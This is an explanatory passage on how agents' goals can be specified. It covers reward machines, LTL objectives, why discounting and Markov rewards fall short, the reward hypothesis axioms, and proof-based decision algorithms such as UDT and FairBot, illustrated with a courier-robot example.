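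In *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner*, Rens (2010) notes that Golog programs restrict the actions a planner must search. The courier's program leaves only two plans to compare, instead of every possible sequence of turns. But the interpreter finds only the best way to carry out that program. If the programmer didn't mention a tow rope, the interpreter won't evaluate plans that include taking one. Rens extended DTGolog to agents that can't observe their exact state, and put the resulting planner inside a BDI architecture.

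DTProbLog, published by Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues in 2010, attaches utilities to logical atoms, which here are simple statements such as "late". This program describes the courier's choice for the owner of the spare parts, with the option of taking a rope:

```
0.9::clear.
?::short.
?::rope.
on_time :- short, clear.
late :- \+short.
late :- short, \+clear, rope.
utility(on_time, 1).
utility(late, 0.95).
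utility(rope, -0.02).
```

The road is clear with probability 0.9, and the question marks indicate the robot's decisions. The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\\+" means "not". As before, a robot with the rope arrives late if the road is blocked, but carrying the rope now reduces utility by 0.02. "Stranded" has a utility of 0, so it needs no line.

DTProbLog searches for the best set of decisions. It evaluates each set by multiplying each atom's utility by the probability that the atom is true and adding the results.

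| Decisions | Probability of "on time" | Probability of "late" | Cost of rope | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no rope | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Short route, rope | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.975 |
| Long route, no rope | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Long route, rope | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The best choice is the short route with a rope, although the long route was better when the robot had no rope. Each additional decision doubles the number of rows, so DTProbLog compiles programs into decision diagrams, graphs that share repeated parts of the calculation. It also has approximate methods for larger problems.

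Adding up utilities works only if the value of one atom doesn't depend on the others. If lateness is worse for hot lunches, the programmer has to define a new atom, such as "late hot lunch", with its own utility.

Answer set programming has a simpler way to rank solutions. A program states rules and constraints, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy them. An answer set may violate a weak constraint, but each violation adds a penalty with a weight and a priority level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level, then uses lower levels to break ties. If stranding a robot is penalised at a higher level than delivering late, one stranded robot is worse than any number of late deliveries.

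Weak constraints rank answer sets, not gambles. If the program leaves open whether the road is clear, the solver can pick an answer set in which it is clear. The solution with no penalty has the courier taking the short route on a clear road, so the solver has in effect chosen the road's condition as well as the route. This is the same choice as the optimistic courier's. A programmer could instead give the routes penalties of 10 and 5, in proportion to their expected losses of 0.1 and 0.05, but would have to work out those losses outside the program.

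### Formulas about whole trajectories

A designer may have an objective but no numbers to put in such a program. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express objectives about everything that happens over time, as opposed to only the final state. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including F for "eventually", G for "always", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Two formulas for the courier are:

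- F delivered ("eventually delivered"), which is true if the parcel is delivered at some step.
- F G charger ("eventually always at the charger"), which is true if the robot stays at the charger forever from some step on.

The order of the operators matters. G F charger means that the robot keeps returning to the charger, though it may also keep leaving.

In *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, Son, Pontelli and Baral write formulas like these for a transport robot. One requires the robot to leave a certain location immediately whenever it gets there, and another requires it to be holding nothing at the end. A classical planning goal could express the second requirement but not the first.

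A trajectory either satisfies a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula or doesn't, so under uncertainty the usual objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. This probability is the expected utility when trajectories that satisfy the formula are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. This utility function comes from a formula the designer wrote beforehand, unlike one built from whatever a policy does. Because the utility is all-or-nothing, a formula such as "the parcel is eventually delivered" gives late delivery the same utility as early delivery.

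Standard learning algorithms maximise a total or average of step-by-step rewards rather than a utility over whole trajectories, so the designer has to find rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the utility would.

### How a reward machine works

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error in an environment that researchers usually model as an MDP. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Researchers commonly combine rewards in one of two ways. The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The limit average is the long-run average reward per step.

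A reward machine adds a small memory, so that rewards can also depend on the past. For "eventually delivered", a designer can build and use one as follows:

1. Write a labelling function that reports which statements are true at each step, such as "delivered".
2. Translate the formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of internal states and reads the labels one at a time. Here it needs two states, "waiting" and "done". It starts in "waiting", moves to "done" when it reads "delivered", and stays there.
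3. Attach a reward of 0 to each step in "waiting" and 1 to each step in "done". The automaton is now a reward machine.
4. Pair each state of the robot with each state of the machine, as in "at the depot, waiting". The reward now depends only on the current pair, so it is Markov.
5. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says that the reward machine provides just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov. *DeepDFA* (2026) follows the same steps for a version of LTL that covers finite trajectories.

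The machine gives a trajectory a limit average of 1 if the parcel ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected average is therefore the probability of delivery, which is what the designer wanted to maximise. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that limit averages work for every objective of reaching something or always staying safe.

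"Eventually always at the charger" is harder. Its automaton can also have two states, "home" and "away", and the formula is true if the automaton is in "away" only finitely often. The obvious rewards are 1 for "home" and 0 for "away". But suppose the robot can use either a shared charger, which it has to leave for one step in every twenty, or a private charger up a steep ramp, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.1.

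| | Expected average reward | Probability of satisfying the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Shared charger | 0.95 | 0 |
| Private charger | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rewards favour the shared charger, where the robot never settles. Alur and colleagues prove that for the related objective G F, "infinitely often", no reward machine that reads only the labels leads to optimal behaviour in every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do so.

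*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved that a machine can turn any LTL formula into an objective based on long-run average reward. The machine records which transitions have occurred and uses them to identify loops of behaviour that would satisfy the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot keeps to such a loop. In the shared charger example, the rewards stop after the machine records the robot leaving, so the long-run average is 0. The designer doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the robot always observes its state. The machine's size can be exponential.

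Le and colleagues also prove that some formulas require memory. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. With a Markov reward, one visit does not affect an infinite average, so a car that never visits the station does as well as one that visits it once.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) translates absolute liveness objectives into average rewards, without needing a model of the environment or periodic resets. This narrower class contains objectives that remain satisfied when any finite history is added before a run that satisfies them. Both courier formulas qualify, but "exactly once" does not. The method outperformed discounting-based methods on several benchmarks.

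### Why discounting fails

Discounted sums of rewards do not reliably capture even the objective "eventually delivered". Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. The short route takes 10 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81. The long route takes 60 minutes and always succeeds, so its value is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. The robot takes the short route, although the long one is more likely to result in delivery.

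A discount factor of 0.999 fixes this by giving the short route a value of 0.89 and the long one 0.94. But if the long route takes 200 minutes, its value falls to 0.82 and the robot takes the short route again. Any discount factor causes the same mistake if the long route is slow enough.

Alur and colleagues prove that a cleverer choice of rewards does not avoid the problem. In their theorem, the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and has to fix bounded rewards and a discount factor in advance. For some sets of states and actions, whatever rewards and discount factor the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which a policy maximises the discounted reward but not the probability of reaching the goal.

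A courier version of the proof gives the robot two options, a road straight to the customer and a queue.

1. If the road always works and the queue never moves, only the road leads to a delivery. The rewards must therefore favour the road by some margin.
2. Now suppose the queue does move, but so rarely that it almost certainly stays still for the first thousand steps. To the robot, this is nearly the same as a queue that never moves, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible.
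3. Give the road a tiny chance of failure, too small to cancel its margin. The rewards still favour the road, but the queue is now the only option that is certain to lead to a delivery.

The argument allows rewards to depend on the whole history, so a reward machine doesn't help. The discounted sum fails here, but expected utility does not, since a utility of 1 for delivery and 0 for no delivery correctly ranks the queue first. Alur and colleagues also describe translations that work once the discount factor is high enough, but the threshold depends on the unknown probabilities.

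### Why some formulas are hard to learn

Even when a formula has a suitable reward, there may be no guarantee on how long it takes to learn a good policy. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of trials. That limit may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

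Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula meets this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is satisfied. "Delivered within 30 steps" therefore meets it, while "eventually delivered" and "eventually always at the charger" do not.

This is because a rare event can determine which policy is best. Suppose a gate has two buttons. One opens it and the other jams it for good, each with probability *p* per press, and otherwise nothing happens. A robot that knows which button opens the gate is certain to get through eventually if it keeps pressing it. A robot that has to learn this finds out within *N* presses with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 1,000 presses, this is about 63% if *p* is one in a thousand and 0.1% if *p* is one in a million. The robot doesn't know *p* either, so it can't know how many presses are enough.

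Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because, when *p* is tiny, any delivery comes too late to be worth much, so choosing the wrong button loses almost no reward. Le and colleagues' method eventually learns an optimal policy for any LTL formula by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take. The robot knows its objective throughout, so the difficulty comes from its limited knowledge of the environment rather than from the lack of a utility function.

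### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Some tasks have no suitable Markov reward even when the environment is fully known. Suppose the courier makes a morning run and an evening run every day, and can take the north or south road each time. For security, its owner wants the two runs to use different roads, in either order. The courier's state records only whether it is morning or evening, so there are four deterministic policies.

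Let M(north) and M(south) be the rewards for taking each road in the morning, and E(north) and E(south) the rewards in the evening. Every day is the same, so one day's rewards are enough to compare the policies.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Discounted reward for one day |
|---|---|---|
| North, then south | Yes | M(north) + γE(south) |
| South, then north | Yes | M(south) + γE(north) |
| North both times | No | M(north) + γE(north) |
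| South both times | No | M(south) + γE(south) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to M(north) + M(south) + γE(north) + γE(south), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards and discount factor can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

This is a version of a counterexample in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a task if the total discounted rewards from the starting state put the policies or trajectories in the required order. They prove that, under each definition, some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. They assume a finite environment with a given discount factor, deterministic rewards, and deterministic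 policies that depend only on the current state.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

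The courier's owner still has a utility function, which gives 1 to a day when the robot takes two different roads and 0 to any other. Adding memory also solves the problem. If the evening state records which road the robot took in the morning, a reward of 1 for taking the other road is enough. The counterexample therefore shows a limit of Markov rewards, not of expected utility.

That conclusion depends on what counts as an outcome. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) remarks that preferences for a set of acceptable policies can violate the independence axiom. If the outcomes are only how often the robot takes each road in the morning and in the evening, tossing a coin once to choose between the two acceptable policies gives the same average frequencies as tossing it to choose between the two unacceptable ones. If the outcomes are whole days, the two coin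 tosses are different lotteries, and the owner can prefer one without violating independence. Miura also proves that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can't, for example, check that the courier brings back as many empty crates as it has delivered if there is no limit on the number of crates. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function, which designers otherwise have to adapt to the tasks they want to express.

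### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) determines exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

If preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function *u* over histories represents them. The reward for each step can then be the change in *u* at that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

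For the reward to be Markov, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any step *t* and any two histories A and B that might follow it. The axiom requires that

u(*t*, then A) − u(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on *t* but not on A or B. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of preferences between lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose a utility function.) They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and follows the rule

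u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*),

where r(*t*) is a Markov reward for the step and *h* is the rest of the history.

The courier's owner violates the fifth axiom. An evening on the south road is better than one on the north road if the morning was spent on the north road, and worse if the morning was spent on the south road. Since γ(*t*) can't be negative, the axiom would require an evening on the south road to be both better and worse than one on the north road.

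The first four axioms therefore determine whether a utility function exists, and the fifth determines whether it splits into Markov rewards. The theorem doesn't show that anyone's goals satisfy these axioms. To get from histories to policies, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. This assumption rules out another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches.

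*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. On this view, the theorem describes which preferences Markov rewards can express.

### Several objectives, risk and what is possible

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three kinds of task that designers might want. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms often find only an imperfect policy in complex environments. If the reward only had to make one given deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist.

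| Kind of task | Example for the courier | When a Markov reward expresses it | Can a utility function represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective | Deliver as many parcels as possible, with at most one breakage a week on average | Only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards | Not in this example |
| Risk-sensitive | Be cautious about total earnings | Never for the standard cautious utility functions, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and all trajectories count | Yes |
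| Modal | Always be able to return to the charger | In each known environment, but generally not with one reward for all environments | Yes, if outcomes include what was possible |

The limit on breakages conflicts with expected utility. Suppose a careful plan delivers 10 parcels a week with no breakages, and a fast plan delivers 20 with two breakages. The owner has to choose the careful plan, because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a week in the depot. On average, the careful option then delivers 5 parcels with no breakages, and the fast option delivers 10 with one breakage, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers the fast option, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another that violates continuity.

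Adding memory cannot fix this, because the limit applies to an average over possible weeks, not to each individual week. If the owner instead wanted at most one breakage in any actual week, a utility function could penalise weeks with more than one.

Designers can still train agents on objectives that no utility function represents. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for several of them, including lexicographic objectives, in which a second reward matters only when policies tie on the first. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* also includes a lexicographic method, which first finds the policies most likely to satisfy a formula, then maximises a separate average reward among them.

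Risk-sensitive tasks are different because expected utility has been a standard way to represent caution about a total since Bernoulli. Suppose the owner's utility is the square root of the robot's total earnings, and the robot can choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. With no earnings so far, the sure payment is better (an expected utility of 2.24 against 1.66). With 100 already earned, the gamble is slightly better (10.27 against 10.25). The right choice depends on past earnings, so a reward that ignores them can't express the owner's preferences. If the robot's state includes its total so far, the reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. Abel and Ho describe work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on decision-making that tracks a running quantity in this way, for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

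Modal tasks depend on what the robot could have done as well as on what it did. In a familiar building, an engineer can list every place from which the robot can't get back to the charger and penalize each one, but a building with different locked doors would need a new list. The same trip can be safe in one building and reckless in the other, so the utility has to depend on both the trip and the building. Savage's theory allows this because an outcome can include anything the agent cares about. LTL can't express the requirement because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

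Skalse and Abate argue that modal objectives could make robots safer outside the simulators that engineers train them in. A simulator may underestimate how easily a robot slips from a risky position into an unsafe one. A robot that has learned to avoid risky positions has some protection against that error, but one that has learned to avoid only unsafe positions may not.

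## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

If a robot's program is deterministic, it is hard to define what else the robot could have done. For example, a courier robot whose program always takes the long route will never take the short one. Savage's theory avoids this difficulty by taking the outcomes of every act as given. But suppose an agent isn't given these outcomes, and instead knows its own program and the larger program that describes the world, including the agent. It then has to work out what would happen if it did things that its program may never do.

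Around 2010, a few programmers and researchers designed agents that choose actions by logical deduction. Such an agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do *a*, the result is *u*", and takes the action with the best proven result. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes online as cousin_it, described one in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), with Newcomb's problem as his test case.

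### Newcomb's problem

In this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person faces two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the closed box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already prepared the closed box, putting the million in only if it predicted that the person would leave the open box.

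| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better whatever was predicted, so it dominates taking only the closed box. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The choice is strong evidence about the prediction but doesn't cause it, and decision theorists disagree about whether that evidence should affect the choice.

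Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. If the closed box has probability *q* of containing the million, whatever the person does now, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

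The two theories use the same utilities and both maximise an expected value, but they recommend different actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that maximising expected utility doesn't determine the best action without a method for evaluating counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### The algorithm, line by line

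Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) develops an idea of his and Vladimir Nesov's. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its program everywhere that program runs. In the model, Newcomb's problem is itself a program:

```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == "closed" else 0
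    if agent() == "closed":
        return closed_box
    return open_box + closed_box
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both run the same program, so they always match.

The agent can read both programs. It uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs. It also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. To learn whether a sentence is provable, the agent asks whether a program that searches for its proof would stop. No real computer can do this in general, so the algorithm is a definition of a good choice rather than something to run. It has three steps:

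1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For every action *a*, find a value *u* such that S proves "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*". Give up if any action has no such value.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then step 1 finds no proof in Newcomb's problem. If it found a proof that the agent won't take some action, the agent would take that action, and S would have proved a false statement.

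For step 2, S can replace each call to `agent()` with "closed". The closed box then contains a million and the program returns 1,000,000. If S substitutes "both" instead, the closed box is empty and the program returns 1,000. Neither proof requires analyzing the agent's own program. Step 3 therefore picks the closed box.

Step 2 also can't find some other value first if S is sound. Suppose S also proved that taking the closed box yields 42. Since S proves that it yields 1,000,000 as well, S could conclude that the agent doesn't take the closed box. Step 1 would make that conclusion false, so a sound S can't prove it.

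A program that always takes the closed box would also get the million, but Slepnev's algorithm handles many other world programs, and nobody has to specify where the agent's copies are. If the predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent, and S can prove that the two versions are equivalent, the agent still takes the closed box.

### Where the values enter

Only step 3 compares values, and its result depends only on which is highest. Replacing 1,000,000 and 1,000 with 2 and 1 would not change the choice.

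The agent has to be able to compare utilities, but *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that no general method can tell whether two real numbers are equal, even with the oracle. It suggests that the agent spend a limited time searching for proofs of "if I do *a*, the result is at least *u*", where *u* is a rational number, and then take the action with the highest proven minimum.

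Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure that uses a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst instead of numerical utilities. Starting with the best outcome, the procedure checks each action in turn and returns the first one that Peano arithmetic proves leads to that outcome. If no action qualifies, it moves on to the next outcome. If it reaches the end of the list, it returns a default action.

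| Outcome tried | Proof that taking the closed box leads to it? | Proof that taking both leads to it? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | No | No |
| $1,000,000 | Yes, so take the closed box | Not checked |

The dollar amounts are only names for outcomes. The procedure needs an order in which to try the outcomes, but no utilities. It can also work with incomplete preferences, given any list of outcomes in which no worse one comes before a better one. As long as the proofs are genuine, the agent then never accepts an outcome when it could have proved that another action leads to a better one.

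### Five dollars or ten

Without a safeguard, an agent that reasons about itself can fail at a much easier choice. It can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible.

The trouble arises because, in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can therefore prove both that taking it would yield nothing and that taking it would yield a million dollars.

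*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" for some sentence S, then the system can prove S. So the system can prove that its proofs of a sentence are reliable only when it can prove that sentence.

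Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search turns up a proof that favours the $5, so the agent takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument relies only on the two programs, and the formal system can carry it out.
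4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and P is true, so the agent can't discover a mistake by thinking longer.

Their agent is biased in that it takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looks for any proof about both actions, shortest first, takes the $10 in this case because the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this protection is fragile. If the world program runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof gets longer, but the spurious one doesn't because it need not involve that part of the program.

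Slepnev also gives the agent a separate proof finder, which accepts only proofs that taking the $5 is best. The agent checks each proof and acts on it if it is valid. By Löb's theorem, the proof finder succeeds, and the agent takes the $5. Checking that an argument is valid therefore doesn't protect an agent from whoever selects the arguments. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of spurious proofs.

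An agent that calculates expected utilities from conditional probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined. Some uncertainty makes the probability defined, but the result may still not be sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a robot is confident that it will turn left, and that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it turns right, it is probably broken, so it calculates a very low expected utility for turning right and may keep turning left for that reason alone.

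Designers can make an agent occasionally try each action at random so that it learns the real results. But random actions can have different results from predictable ones. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read the guard's program. The guard might get away with a rare random theft, but the employer would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

### Acting against a proof about oneself

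Step 1 of the halting-oracle algorithm, which its inventors call "playing chicken with the universe", fixes the $5 and $10 case. If S proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, so a sound S cannot prove this. This leaves only the genuine results, that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. The agent never has to carry out step 1, because being programmed to do so is enough.

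Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, finds that for a class of simple agents, this rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. However, the agent needs the oracle to confirm that no proof of any length exists, and the guarantee depends on S being sound, which can't be proved in S. An engineer also can't use S to prove that a courier robot will never drive into a river, because the courier would respond to such a proof by driving in. The engineer would have to use a stronger system that the courier doesn't consult.

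Soares and Fallenstein's ranked list gives the agent similar protection without a separate step. Suppose the agent tries the outcome "$10" first and looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to it. If there were such a proof, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and the agent goes on to find the genuine proof for taking the $10. The same reasoning appears in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, where the agent searches for proofs up to a length limit and takes the action with the highest value it has proved. A proof about an action the agent doesn't take may be spurious, but when the agent acts on a proof, it makes the "if" part true, so the "then" part must be true too. The limit has to be long enough for the agent to find the genuine proof.

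This protection disappears when someone uses the procedure to judge a different program. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always picks the worst of three actions. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't pick the middle action, and therefore also proves that picking it would lead to the best outcome. If the procedure checks the middle action first, it recommends that action.

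The same thing can happen with the courier that always takes the long route. Peano arithmetic proves that the courier doesn't take the short route, so it also proves "if the courier takes the short route, it arrives on time", even on a day when the short route is certainly blocked. To judge a rule-following robot by what it could have done, an observer needs something like Savage's table, which separates the robot's choice from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant argue that choices like the one between $5 and $10 look easy to us because we have already made that separation.

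### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players who can't influence each other end up with 1 each.

Programs that can read each other's code can base their choices on it. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, but changing a comment in one of them makes both defect.

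*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that respond to what an opponent does rather than to how its code is written. The paper uses a modal logic, which is ordinary logic with an extra operator, in this case □, where □X means "Peano arithmetic proves X". One of the programs, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with FairBot.

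When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

- By their definitions, □B → A and □A → B.
- If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. That is, □(A and B) → (A and B).
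- Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Here, the theorem that misled the agent with the $5 bill produces the better result for both players.

If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so misses the chance to get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof it uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't rule out that an opponent such as FairBot would prove something false and cooperate with a defector.

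| Program | Payoff against CooperateBot | Payoff against a program that always defects | Payoff against a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

None of these programs contains utilities. FairBot contains only a rule about proofs, without even a ranking of outcomes. The payoffs matter to the people who choose which program to submit. If one of them submits FairBot, the other can't do better than mutual cooperation, so when both submit FairBot, neither gains by switching programs. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs.

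*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that is closer to Slepnev's. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". If it could prove that it will defect, it could also prove this conditional, so it would cooperate, much as step 1 requires.

Real programs can't search for ever, so Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that give up after checking all proofs up to length *k*. Two copies of such a FairBot cooperate if *k* is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit value for how large *k* must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of these length-limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer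 checks every step of a proof. Levine also describes an alternative approach in which a program runs its opponent's code and responds to the simulated choice. To keep two such programs from simulating each other for ever, each has a small probability of acting without simulating.

### Preferences without utilities

Soares and Fallenstein assume for simplicity that preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but say that their problems arise "regardless of how preferences are encoded". They are right about the cases above in which each action has one definite result. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the choice between $5 and $10 and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy all remain puzzling for an agent that only ranks outcomes. An agent with a single goal can have trouble too. If the goal is "at least $10" and the agent can prove that it won't take the $5, it can also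 prove that taking the $5 achieves the goal.

In another case, a blackmailer can predict what an agent will do and threatens the agent only if it will pay. The agent does best if it is left alone, worse if it pays $100 million, and worst if it refuses and loses $150 million. After a threat, paying is better than refusing, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, which is why the blackmailer threatens it. The ranked-list procedure, which needs only the order of the three outcomes, starts with "left alone", finds a proof that refusing leads to that outcome, and refuses.

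Their procedure does badly in a game that also needs only a ranking. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is good at predicting people, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would pay nothing. Its ability to predict the human has cost it money, and assigning utilities to the dollars wouldn't help.

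The remark does not cover choices between gambles. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their procedure has trouble when results depend on chance. Suppose the procedure controls the courier and ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as "on time", "late" and "stranded". The short route is clear with probability 0.9, so there is no proof that taking it gets the parcel there on time, but there is a proof that the long route gets it there late. The procedure therefore takes the long route for every owner, including the owner of the hot lunches, for whom the short route is much better.

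A predictor that makes random mistakes causes a similar problem. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, the agent can't prove that either choice leads to a particular sum, so the procedure falls back on its default action. To compare average payouts, as evidential decision theory does, the agent has to use the amounts, not just their order. Taking only the closed box has the higher average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the open box contained $500,000, the threshold would be 75%, although the four possible sums would still be in the same order.

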